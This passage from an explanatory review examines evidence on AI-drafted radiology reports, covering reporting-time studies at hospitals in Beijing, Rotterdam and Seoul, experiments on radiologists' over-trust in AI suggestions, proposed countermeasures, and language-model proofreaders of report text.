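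Selection could affect this result much more than chance. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, they may have used it on easier cases, where reports would contain fewer errors anyway. If the radiologists who adopted it were better or less hurried than the others, their reports would also score well. Random allocation would rule out both explanations. The result also comes from a company evaluating its own product, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

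A radiologist who reads the image fully and then uses the draft as a second opinion might miss fewer findings but take longer. In an interview introduced by Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026), Nina Kottler discusses research in which drafted CT and X-ray reports improved both detection and efficiency, but the introduction gives no figures for either.

The First Read results don't contradict Northwestern's finding of no difference in quality. A study would need about 2,700 reports with drafts and 2,700 without to reliably detect a fall from 4.8% to 3.3%. Northwestern's reviewers had 200 chest reports of each, so they could easily have missed an improvement of that size, or an equally large decline.

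The addendum rate is even less sensitive to changes in report quality. If important discrepancies were as common in Northwestern's reports as in the chest radiograph reports written without First Read, there would be about 37 of them for every addendum. The quality of drafted reports could therefore change considerably before the addendum rate changed noticeably.

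## Reporting times at two Beijing hospitals over several years

Liu and colleagues used records from April 2018 to March 2022 at two Beijing hospitals with dual validation, Anzhen and Tsinghua Changgung. Most other hospital studies of AI reporting tools compare two short periods, and many involve radiologists who sign their own reports.

The AI is older than the systems that draft whole reports, and much narrower because it writes only about lung nodules on chest CT. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much time a current system would save by drafting the full report. They are more useful for seeing how the effect of an AI tool changes over several years of dual validation.

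The researchers analysed 185,044 reports by 74 radiologists. Of the reports, 78,701 were on chest CT and the rest were on CT of other parts of the body, mostly the head and abdomen. As in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, the published times cover only the junior radiologists' work.

### Chest scans compared with other scans

Drafting times can change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a heavier workload. Difference-in-differences is meant to remove such changes by taking the change in a group that the AI affected and subtracting the change over the same period in a group that it did not affect. Here the AI worked only on chest CT, so other CT scans served as the comparison.

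| Average drafting time (minutes) | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest CT | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other CT | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest CT | 6.09 | 7.18 | No data |
| Changgung, other CT | 7.70 | 7.90 | No data |

In Anzhen's first year with AI, drafting time fell by 0.76 minutes for chest CT and by 0.06 minutes for other CT. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two:

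(8.46 − 9.22) − (7.30 − 7.36) = −0.70 minutes

By the second year, the same calculation gives

(6.63 − 9.22) − (7.39 − 7.36) = −2.62 minutes

The paper's own estimate is −2.66, and the small difference is probably due to the paper's statistical adjustments. Drafting chest CT reports took 28% less time than before AI.

Liu and colleagues write that this would save two hours a day for a radiologist who reads more than 50 scans, but that is true only if nearly all the scans are of the chest. Chest scans made up 46% of the study's Anzhen reports after the hospital started using AI, so a radiologist with that mix would save about an hour on 50 scans.

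The method works only if drafting times for chest CT and other CT would have changed by the same amount without AI. These times had moved in parallel before AI, but Anzhen had only nine months of data from that period. The pandemic began between the first and second years. The researchers excluded January to August 2020, but patients after that period may still have differed from those before it.

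The mix of patients seems to have changed. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, took a random sample of chest CT patients from the same hospitals and years. At Anzhen, the share of inpatients fell from 34% before AI to 15% afterwards, and the share of patients aged 55 or over fell from 69% to 59%. Scans of younger patients who are well enough to live at home may be quicker to report.

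The 20-point fall in the share of inpatients can't explain the whole saving. Inpatients' scans would have to take 13 minutes longer to report than other patients' scans for the fall to cut the average by 2.6 minutes. If they took three minutes longer, the fall would account for 0.6 minutes, which is most of the first-year saving but less than a quarter of the second-year saving.

At Changgung, chest CT reports took an estimated 0.90 minutes longer to draft after AI was introduced, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 minutes shorter to 2.08 minutes longer, so the difference could be due to chance.

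### Why the combined result is misleading

For both hospitals together, the timing study reports that AI added 0.86 minutes to each chest CT report, a statistically significant increase. This is hard to reconcile with the separate results, in which AI shortened reporting by 1.37 minutes at Anzhen over the whole period with AI and lengthened it by 0.90 minutes at Changgung. Those two figures average to an increase of 0.86 minutes only if Changgung has 98% of the weight, but it supplied only a quarter of the chest scans reported after the hospitals introduced AI.

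The likely cause is a change in where the scans came from. Anzhen introduced its AI in January 2019 and Changgung in June 2021, so Anzhen supplied 20.6% of the chest scans in the "before" group and 75.0% in the "after" group. Anzhen's juniors were also much slower on chest CT to begin with. If AI had made no difference at either hospital, the average drafting time for chest CT would still have risen:

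before: 0.206 × 9.22 + 0.794 × 6.09 = 6.73 minutes

after: 0.750 × 9.22 + 0.250 × 6.09 = 8.44 minutes

The average for other CT would have fallen by 0.1 minutes for the same reason. The changing mix of hospitals alone would therefore make AI appear to add about 1.8 minutes per report.

Liu and colleagues adjusted for the hospital by having their model add a fixed number of minutes to every report from one of the two. A single number can't describe the difference between the hospitals, because before AI, Anzhen's juniors were 3.13 minutes slower than Changgung's on chest CT but 0.34 minutes faster on other CT. A rough calculation from the published averages and scan counts suggests that the adjustment removes only about 0.2 of the 1.8 minutes. The model would need a separate starting level for chest CT at each hospital.

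This is a known weakness of the method. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) works out the bias that arises when researchers wrongly assume that their groups' make-up stays the same, and proposes a test of that assumption.

Liu and colleagues advise caution about the combined figure, a loss of 0.86 minutes per report, which they attribute to the hospitals' different timelines. Weighting each hospital's estimate by its share of the chest scans reported after AI arrived instead gives a saving of about 0.8 minutes per report, though this still averages two hospitals with opposite results.

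### Learning, seniority and local systems

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI slows juniors at first, while they learn how to use it and when to trust it, but saves them time later. Anzhen's larger saving in the second year fits this, and radiologists at both hospitals rated the tool highly in a survey. But Anzhen's juniors were faster with AI even in the first year. Only Changgung showed an initial slowdown, and it was not statistically significant.

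Changgung's data with AI cover only September 2021 to March 2022, so nobody can tell whether its juniors would have sped up later. The two hospitals' first-year estimates already differed by 1.6 minutes, with a margin of error of about 1.3, which suggests that Changgung's shorter follow-up does not fully explain the gap between them.

Experience is one possible explanation, since Anzhen's radiologists were more senior and may have adapted faster. However, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in the effect of AI by seniority. Their test was probably weak, because seniority is hard to separate from the other differences between the two hospitals.

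The hospitals also used different software. Anzhen's tool came from the company Yitu and Changgung's from Deepwise, though the researchers describe their functions as comparable. Yitu's tool became part of Deepwise's framework in 2021. Software improvements could also have made drafting faster over the years, even if the juniors learned nothing.

Anzhen also had more room to cut reporting time, because its juniors had been spending three minutes longer on each chest CT than Changgung's. By the second year, they were only slightly faster than Changgung's juniors with AI.

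The order in which juniors looked at the scan and the AI output may matter most. The systematic review *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* covers six papers that timed radiologists using nodule software. Reporting time fell by 11.3% to 30% when radiologists saw the AI output from the start, but rose by 11% to 26% when they read the scan unaided before seeing it.

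Changgung's increase was 15% and Anzhen's second-year saving was 28%, so each lies within one of those ranges. According to the accuracy study, radiologists in China are supposed to make the diagnosis themselves and then check it with AI, although some may rely on the AI results. The difference in times could be explained if Changgung's juniors followed this rule and Anzhen's gradually stopped. This is a guess, because the published results don't show the order of reading. If it is right, Anzhen's juniors learned, among other things, to skip the unaided search, and their seniors would have received less thoroughly checked drafts.

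### What seniors changed

Liu and colleagues rely on the accuracy study for their view that AI-assisted drafting does not substantially burden seniors. The study used the senior's report as the correct answer, so it did not measure accuracy after senior review, although they suggest it did.

For the accuracy study, researchers sampled about 200 patients a month, 12,889 in all, and photographed the image system's record of seniors' changes to juniors' drafts. At Anzhen, the share of reports in which seniors changed the nodule findings rose from 4.73% before AI to 7.23% afterwards. At Changgung, it rose from 6.67% to 7.77%, an increase that could be due to chance.

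For other lung abnormalities, such as patchy shadows, the share of reports that seniors changed hardly moved at either hospital. The rise at Anzhen was therefore specific to the findings that the AI covered. The published error rates also show which way the seniors' corrections went:

| Per 1,000 chest CT reports | Senior added a missed nodule | Senior removed a reported nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
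| Anzhen, before AI | 33 | 14 | 47 |
| Anzhen, with AI | 28 | 44 | 72 |
| Changgung, before AI | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Changgung, with AI | 60 | 17 | 78 |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Anzhen's juniors made slightly fewer omission errors with AI but three times as many commission errors. At Changgung, seniors added more missed nodules than before. They could see the AI output too, so they may have used it to find nodules that the juniors had overlooked or dismissed.

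The yearly figures from Anzhen are less reassuring. Seniors removed a nodule from about 34 reports per 1,000 in the first year and 60 in the second, the year with the largest reported saving in the timing study. Juniors may have saved some of that time by accepting the AI's nodules without much checking, which left seniors to remove the false ones. Seniors may also have become stricter about tiny nodules, since radiologists disagree about which are worth reporting. In the third year, seniors changed the nodule findings in 6.08% of reports, which is not clearly different from the rate before AI.

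None of these counts includes errors that both doctors missed. After Anzhen began using AI, the share of its patients with a nodule in the senior's report rose from 39% to 55%, and the researchers did not check the extra nodules against biopsies. They acknowledge that AI may have influenced the seniors as well.

The extra corrections probably took little time. If each took a minute, 25 more per 1,000 reports would add only 1.5 seconds to the average review. Checking the additional nodules that turned out to be acceptable would take longer. If a senior minute costs three times as much as a junior minute, seniors would have to spend 52 extra seconds on every chest CT to cancel Anzhen's second-year saving. That would be a large increase for a review that may last only a few minutes. Cancelling the first-year saving would take 14 extra seconds per CT, which is much more plausible.

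Liu and colleagues also extracted the senior radiologists' reporting times from the hospitals' systems but did not publish them. Analyzing those times could show whether reviews of chest CT became longer or shorter than reviews of other scans.

### Nodule software in Rotterdam and Seoul

In the lung-nodule study that Hall describes, published in *Radiology* in September 2026, Jasika Paramasamy and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 39,323 chest CT examinations from the year before and the year after the hospital introduced nodule software. The median time from opening the scan to authorising the final report fell by 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*. This includes any review by a second radiologist, but the published figure does not separate review from drafting.

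The Rotterdam study made only a before-and-after comparison, without a group of other scans to reveal unrelated changes. The largest saving, almost 12 minutes, was on scans synchronised with the heartbeat, which doctors usually order to examine the heart or the aorta. Nodule software seems an unlikely reason for so large a saving on these scans, and the hospital may have changed how it handled them for some other reason.

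Hall reports that thoracic radiologists became 25% faster and general radiologists only 2.6% faster. Specialists may be quicker to judge whether a marked spot is a real nodule, or they may have used the software more. Reports on emergency scans took 7.1% longer, perhaps because nodules are rarely the urgent concern in those cases. The study did not assess diagnostic accuracy.

Nodule software saved no time in a randomised trial in Seoul, according to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*. Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues assigned 911 adults having low-dose chest CT at a health check to a reading with or without the software. The ten thoracic radiologists took an average of 187 seconds with it and 172 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Because assignment was random, a change in patients or working practices is unlikely to have hidden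 a large saving, as either could have in Beijing or Rotterdam. But the trial ran only from May to September 2025, too short to show a second-year gain like the one at Anzhen.

With the software, radiologists in Seoul reported nodules in 52.9% of patients instead of 32.6%, an increase similar to Anzhen's. They also recommended follow-up scans for 15.3% of patients instead of 7.4%. Measuring and describing the extra nodules may have offset any time the software saved. Hwang and colleagues also cite poor integration with the hospital's image system and the extra care radiologists take when AI output affects a real patient's treatment.

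## Over-trust in drafted text and ways to counter it

Hospital records show which errors senior radiologists corrected, but not which ones they missed. Researchers can measure the misses by planting errors in drafted reports, but few have done so. Most of the evidence on over-trust comes from ratings and marks on mammograms, and the findings may not apply to drafted text.

### Chest CT drafts with planted errors

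The closest experiment is by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CT scans, half of them from a template describing a normal chest and half from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 made the drafts by writing the findings of the original report into the template. In half the cases it also introduced one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission.

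Median time from opening the case to signing the report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports and found about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 reports with the drafts (0.27 per report) and about 11 in 29 with the template (0.38 per report). If the errors were independent, these counts would be consistent with anything from 72% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more.

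Three readers are also too few to show how radiologists in general respond. One reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. Acosta and colleagues found no significant difference in errors when they analysed faulty and faultless drafts separately, but each group had only about 15 reports.

The researchers did not report what share of the planted errors the readers caught, the figure a hospital would most want. The faulty drafts must have contained between 15 and 45 planted errors. At most about eight significant errors remained, so either the readers removed many of the planted errors or most of those errors were minor.

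The display may have made false findings easier to notice than missing ones, because it highlighted every abnormal statement in a draft, true or false. A missing finding left only an ordinary template sentence with no highlighting. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company in this field.

No later radiology study appears to have planted errors in full drafts and counted how many reached the signed report. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment outside radiology with planted errors, in which reviewing doctors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

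### Wrong ratings and missing marks on mammograms

Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 ratings were wrong.

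| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, very experienced readers, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as beginners did. They still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. A senior radiologist's experience is therefore some protection against a wrong draft, but not enough to rely on.

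Wrong advice probably caused only part of the fall. The correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, and there is no unaided result to compare with because every reader had a suggestion for every mammogram.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with marks from a commercial detection tool. The researchers deliberately included 28 cases in which the tool had made real errors. It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue in the other 14.

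The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the tool had missed fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. Readers did better with the tool on the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it.

This suggests that readers can dismiss a false mark but are easily misled by a missing one. However, everyone read without AI first, and readers may have become less willing to recall women by the second session. That would also have led them to clear more healthy cases and miss more cancers, so it could explain part of the fall.

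Some readers probably saw the missed cancers but took the lack of a mark from the tool as a reason to dismiss them. In the eye-tracking results, readers fixated (held their gaze on a spot) on these cancers 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved.

Relying on an AI system can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention would be harmful when the cancer is in an area that the AI classifies as normal.

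A third mammography experiment tested both over-trust in AI and a possible remedy, heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the areas the model relied on. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI ratings, and finally with AI ratings and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI ratings up or down by one category.

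When readers saw an altered rating before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. Without heatmaps, the two least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the altered ratings, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced.

The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement, because readers saw them only on their third viewing of the mammograms. The researchers' adjusted estimate, a 44% reduction in the odds of following a wrong rating, is also smaller than the 62% reduction calculated from the raw counts.

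### Where readers look when the report is already filled in

Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a draft report in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*. Six residents and two medical students in Aachen, Germany, reported 35 bedside chest radiographs by typing free text, then by filling in a blank template, and finally by correcting a template that an AI model had filled in. Accuracy is given as kappa, which measures agreement with an expert panel on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

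| Average per radiograph | Free text | Blank template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Accuracy (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gaze on the image, less experienced readers | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Gaze on the image, more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

The template accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, and the AI model accounted for the gain in accuracy. Readers always worked in the same order on the same radiographs, so practice may have contributed to both.

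The less experienced readers looked at the image for about half as long when the AI had filled in the template as when it was blank. With only four such readers, the difference was not statistically significant. The more experienced readers' gaze hardly changed. If the pattern is real, AI drafts in dual validation would mainly reduce how much the junior searches the image. A senior who assumes the junior has looked everywhere would then be more likely to miss something.

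With both templates, readers concentrated on the areas the template asked about and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs. The template had no field for a pneumothorax or a bone abnormality, and the researchers scored only the listed findings. Overlooking a tumour at the top of a lung would not have lowered a reader's score, so the higher accuracy applies only to what the template covered.

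Readers in the experiment also trusted the AI model too little. The model alone reached a kappa of 0.81, but readers correcting its output reached only 0.71, so they evidently replaced many correct entries with wrong ones. The researchers had described the model as a work in progress that could make mistakes, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it. None of the readers was board-certified, so the results are a poor guide to how a senior radiologist would behave.

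### From ratings and marks to prose

Errors in a draft could be easier to resist than a wrong rating, because a reader can delete one statement and keep the rest, whereas accepting a wrong rating means accepting the whole error. However, an unmarked mammogram only lacks a warning, while a draft that omits a nodule may state that the lungs are clear. The senior radiologist would then have to contradict that statement as well as find the nodule.

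Confident wording could add to the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text makes people more likely to accept wrong output, but found no study that tested this directly.

The nearest evidence comes from a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and written reasons from language models. Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but also raised the odds of accepting a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, four of five readers accepted a model's wrong but well-argued diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer.

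Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which is consistent with the mammography results. A typical draft lists findings but includes no argument for them, so it may be less persuasive than these explanations.

People can over-trust text written by humans too. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. Radiologists call over-reliance on an earlier report "satisfaction of report". A senior in dual validation is therefore at some risk of following a wrong draft whether a junior or an AI system wrote it. The important question is whether AI drafts increase that risk.

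That depends partly on how often the drafts are wrong. In the experiments above, 30% to 50% of the suggestions or drafts contained errors. Real drafts contain errors much less often. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found no critical error in 95.4% of reports by the model MAIRA-X and in 97.0% of the original radiologists' reports.

At those rates, 4.6% of AI drafts would contain a critical error, compared with 3.0% of the original reports. A reader who corrected 35% of the faulty AI drafts and introduced no new errors would sign reports as safe as the originals. That target is low, but readers in Taib's study only just exceeded it on the cancers that the tool had missed. Readers also have less reason to keep looking for errors when errors are rarer, as the earlier arithmetic of checking showed.

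### What live use shows about over-trust

Defenders of AI drafts can point to hospitals that use them. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) reports that the Northwestern study found faster documentation with clinical quality maintained. Peer review and addenda there showed no decline in quality. Defenders can also point to Changi, where radiologists removed many AI findings.

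These results make a large overall decline in quality unlikely, but they don't show how often radiologists catch errors in a draft. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an important error and over-trust reduces the share of these errors that radiologists catch from 60% to 40%. One more signed report in every 100 would then contain an important error. That would be four more among the 400 AI-assisted reports that Northwestern's reviewers scored, too few to notice.

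Correct drafts might also prevent more than four errors by including findings that radiologists would have missed. Average report quality would then improve even though radiologists had become worse at catching the AI system's mistakes. Patients would benefit on balance, but the hospital would be at risk if a software update or a new type of scanner made the drafts worse.

### Reading the images before the draft

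The simplest countermeasure is for readers to form their own opinion before they see the AI output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes this as the available protection that needs the fewest resources.

His own experiment gives it little support. When readers saw the altered rating only after making their own decision, they still changed a correct rating to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases. That is only slightly below the 36.1% rate at which readers followed a wrong rating they saw first, and the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points.

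Reading the images before the draft may work better against omissions, which this experiment did not test. A radiologist may be unsure which of two adjacent BI-RADS categories fits a faint shadow, but one who has already found a nodule will probably notice if the draft leaves it out. A radiologist who opens the draft first might never search that part of the lung.

This takes more time, as the studies of lung-nodule software showed. A full draft could make up for some of that time because it also saves writing. Gommers, who led the 2025 gaze study, is now testing whether AI support for mammograms should appear at once or only when the reader asks for it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

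In dual validation, the senior radiologist could look at the images before opening the junior's edited report. This would restore some of the independence the two doctors lose when both start from the same text. If the senior also briefly noted the main findings before opening the report, the hospital could later identify cases where the senior dropped a correct observation after reading the draft.

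### Marking doubtful statements

A draft could mark its uncertain statements so that the senior radiologist knows where to spend time. Dratsch has proposed displaying the probability of each AI output. The Seoul experiment offers some support, because readers made better use of a suggestion when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). This only works if the model is more often right when it is more confident.

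Marking some sentences also implies that readers can skip the others. If readers treat unmarked sentences as the readers in Taib's study treated unmarked mammograms, they will check them less. The system could mark "lungs clear" as doubtful when it detects a possible nodule with too little confidence to report it. This would not help with a nodule it missed completely.

Marks also take time to check. In the same mammography study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Some of the extra time may be because the mammograms with more marks were more complicated. A draft with a third of its sentences marked would probably lose much of its speed advantage.

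Explaining the AI output has produced mixed results. Heatmaps seemed to halve over-trust in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in an earlier experiment, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with a deliberately biased AI model and 63.9% when the model's predictions came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. It shows which parts of the image influenced the model, and a reader may take this as proof that the assessment was well founded.

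### Warnings, training and accountability

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes is easy but unreliable. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest radiographs even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In Aachen, readers who had heard a similar warning rejected correct suggestions. Readers need to know which sentence is wrong, but a general warning only changes how suspicious they are of everything.

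More specific training might help. The Milan researchers suggest teaching radiologists how AI systems commonly fail and discussing cases where human and AI disagreed. Pesapane also recommends that radiologists write one line each time they overrule the model or change their minds because of it. After a year, a department would know where its system tends to fail. The record would leave out errors that nobody noticed, so it would be more complete for false findings than for omissions.

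Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions rely less on automation. This is plausible and may be one reason radiologists are more careful in live use than in experiments. But a senior radiologist already signs each report, so it is unclear what a hospital could do to add accountability. None of these studies tested training or accountability as a remedy for over-trust in drafted reports.

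### Rereading a sample of signed reports

A hospital can measure the problem directly by having radiologists reread a random sample of images without seeing the draft or the signed report. They compare their reading with the report afterwards, and a third radiologist settles disagreements. This reveals both omissions and false statements, which an edit count can't do, as the earlier example showed.

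*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a related check, recommended in the editorial that accompanied Taib's study. The editorial's author, Paola Clauser, advises each hospital to test its AI system regularly on a separate set of local cases, because experienced radiologists who are used to good performance may overlook a decline after a software update. Such a test shows whether the AI system has got worse, while rereading signed reports also shows whether the radiologists have noticed.

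Important errors are rare, so the sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a department rereads 300 radiographs a month and 3% of its signed reports contain a critical error. It would expect to find nine, but could easily find anywhere from three to 15 by chance. If the true rate rose to 4.6%, the expected number would be 14, still within that range. Over a year, the department would expect to find 166 errors at the higher rate instead of 108, a clear difference.

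At two minutes per radiograph, this would take ten hours a month. The department could use some of that time more efficiently by rereading extra cases in which the AI drafted a normal report and the senior signed it unchanged. If both doctors trusted a draft that had missed something, the error would be in this group. The department would have to count these extra cases separately, because including them would distort the overall error rate.

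Rereading is the only one of these measures that a hospital could use to find out whether the others work, but it doesn't prevent errors from reaching the patient's doctor.

### Language models as proofreaders

A language model can check a report for textual errors before the senior radiologist signs it. Reports contain such errors even without AI drafts. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, all drafted by juniors and reviewed by seniors. Two other senior radiologists found at least one textual error in 4.6% of them.

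Wang and colleagues then gave 300 faulty reports, without the images, to the language model Qwen3 and three radiologists. The model found and correctly classified 96% of the 335 errors, compared with 67%, 53% and 45% for the radiologists, in order of experience. The model took about six seconds per report and the radiologists about a minute. Across all 95,582 reports, 90% of those the model flagged contained an error.

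Other models raise more false alarms. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 flagged 207 of 800 real emergency reports, and 117 of those contained a true error. If a radiologist needed 20 seconds to deal with each alert, the alerts would still add only about five seconds per report on average. The senior radiologists judged only what the model flagged, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

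Tests with invented errors are less informative. The developers of another proofreading model acknowledge in an RSNA press release that such errors may not match the complexity of real ones.

All these tools share a limit, which follows from what they receive. A text-only checker can compare one part of a report with another, but not with the image:

| Error | What would reveal it | Can a text-only checker find it? |
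|---|---|---|
| The findings say "left" and the impression says "right" | Another sentence in the report | Yes |
| The findings describe a nodule that the impression leaves out | Another sentence in the report | Yes |
| The whole report names the wrong side | The image, or sometimes the request for the scan | Not from the report alone |
| The report describes pneumonia that isn't there | The image | Not if the text is consistent |
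| No part of the report mentions a visible nodule | The image | No |

Two patients could have identical reports describing clear lungs, even though one has clear lungs and the other has a nodule that everyone missed. A text-only checker receives the same input for both, so even with a better language model it would have no basis for flagging one and passing the other.

In both Chinese studies, an "omission" is a mismatch within the report, usually a finding that appears in the description but not in the impression. DeepSeek-R1 detected all 12 planted omissions of this kind when given a few examples. This doesn't mean the model can find a nodule that the report never mentions, and Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude such findings.

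Many of the changes senior radiologists make to drafts add missing content. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, collected 255 differences between trainees' drafts and attendings' final reports on emergency CT scans of the abdomen, and 171 of them (two-thirds) were additions. A text-only checker might suggest a few of these, such as an addition to the impression, but it could not detect a finding that the trainee never described.

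A checker that also sees the images could in principle catch such omissions. Sun and colleagues gave several models the scan, the trainee's draft and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit was right. The best model agreed with the radiologist's judgement 69% of the time, compared with 48% for a checker that approved every edit. Newer models may do better, but judging a proposed edit is easier than the senior radiologist's task of noticing that a report needs one.

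Access to the source may not be enough either. Fox and colleagues gave language models a transcript of a consultation and a note based on it. The models usually detected added or changed statements, but did little better than chance at detecting removed ones. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two methods that worked this way still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes.

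The equivalent in radiology would be a second AI system that reads the images without access to the draft, lists its findings, then checks whether each one appears in the report. The senior radiologist would see only the discrepancies, after reading the images and before signing. For this to work, the second system would have to make different mistakes from the one that wrote the draft, because a nodule that both systems missed would produce no alert.

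## Reviewers' own accounts and responsibility for the signed report

Radiologists who have used AI drafting tools generally say the tools save them time. Their accounts are good evidence of how much effort the work takes and whether they would keep using a tool, but a poor substitute for measuring how long they take. The accounts are even weaker evidence of whether radiologists trust the drafts too much, because a radiologist who has missed an error doesn't know it.

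### Perceived and measured time

In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists used a system that suggested text for parts of a chest radiograph report. They rated the improvement in writing speed 4, 5 and 4 out of 5, and all three wanted to use the system regularly. Average writing time fell from 114 to 105 seconds, which could be due to chance (P = .08). A radiologist would hardly notice a nine-second difference, so the ratings may reflect how much easier the writing felt.

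In an earlier survey that Liu and colleagues cite, radiologists at the two Beijing hospitals also rated their nodule software highly, giving it 74.3 out of 100 for usability and 4.6 out of 5 for improving efficiency. Yet only the juniors at Anzhen drafted reports faster with it.

The survey combined answers from the two hospitals, but Changgung's radiologists probably rated the software well too. If half the answers came from Anzhen and all of those were 5s, Changgung's would still have averaged 4.2. Radiologists can apparently believe that a tool makes them more efficient even when their recorded times show no gain. They may value not having to measure nodules by hand, or may remember the scans on which the software helped most.

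Liu and colleagues attribute Anzhen's later time savings partly to "growing user confidence", but a single survey can't show that confidence grew. The published averages also combine juniors and seniors.

### Trust in principle and in practice

Readers of AI output often say they would put their own judgement first. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, an interview study, found this among specialists and residents, although both groups also expected to feel more confident with AI.

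*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that flags bleeding in the brain. Half trusted the software when it agreed with them, and only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A third thought the time spent on false alerts outweighed the software's benefits.

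These answers seem to conflict with the mammography experiments, in which even very experienced readers often followed wrong AI suggestions. The tools, readers and situations differed, however. The survey question was about AI output that conflicts with a radiologist's initial impression, and a senior radiologist who opens the draft before the images may not have formed one.

Myronenko and colleagues asked their two readers whether the AI had avoided biasing them toward incorrect conclusions. A reader whom the AI had misled would probably have answered yes, so the question can detect only the mistakes that readers noticed.

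Some people who know these systems well are more cautious. Eun Kyoung Hong led the chest radiograph studies described earlier and has now evaluated more than ten drafting models. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Hong describes the models as generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and worries that radiologists will dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre reports. Louis Blankemeier told Palmer that radiologists' work would shift from dictating to checking and editing, and called this "a very challenging problem" given the length of some reports. Blankemeier runs the drafting company Cognita, so has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

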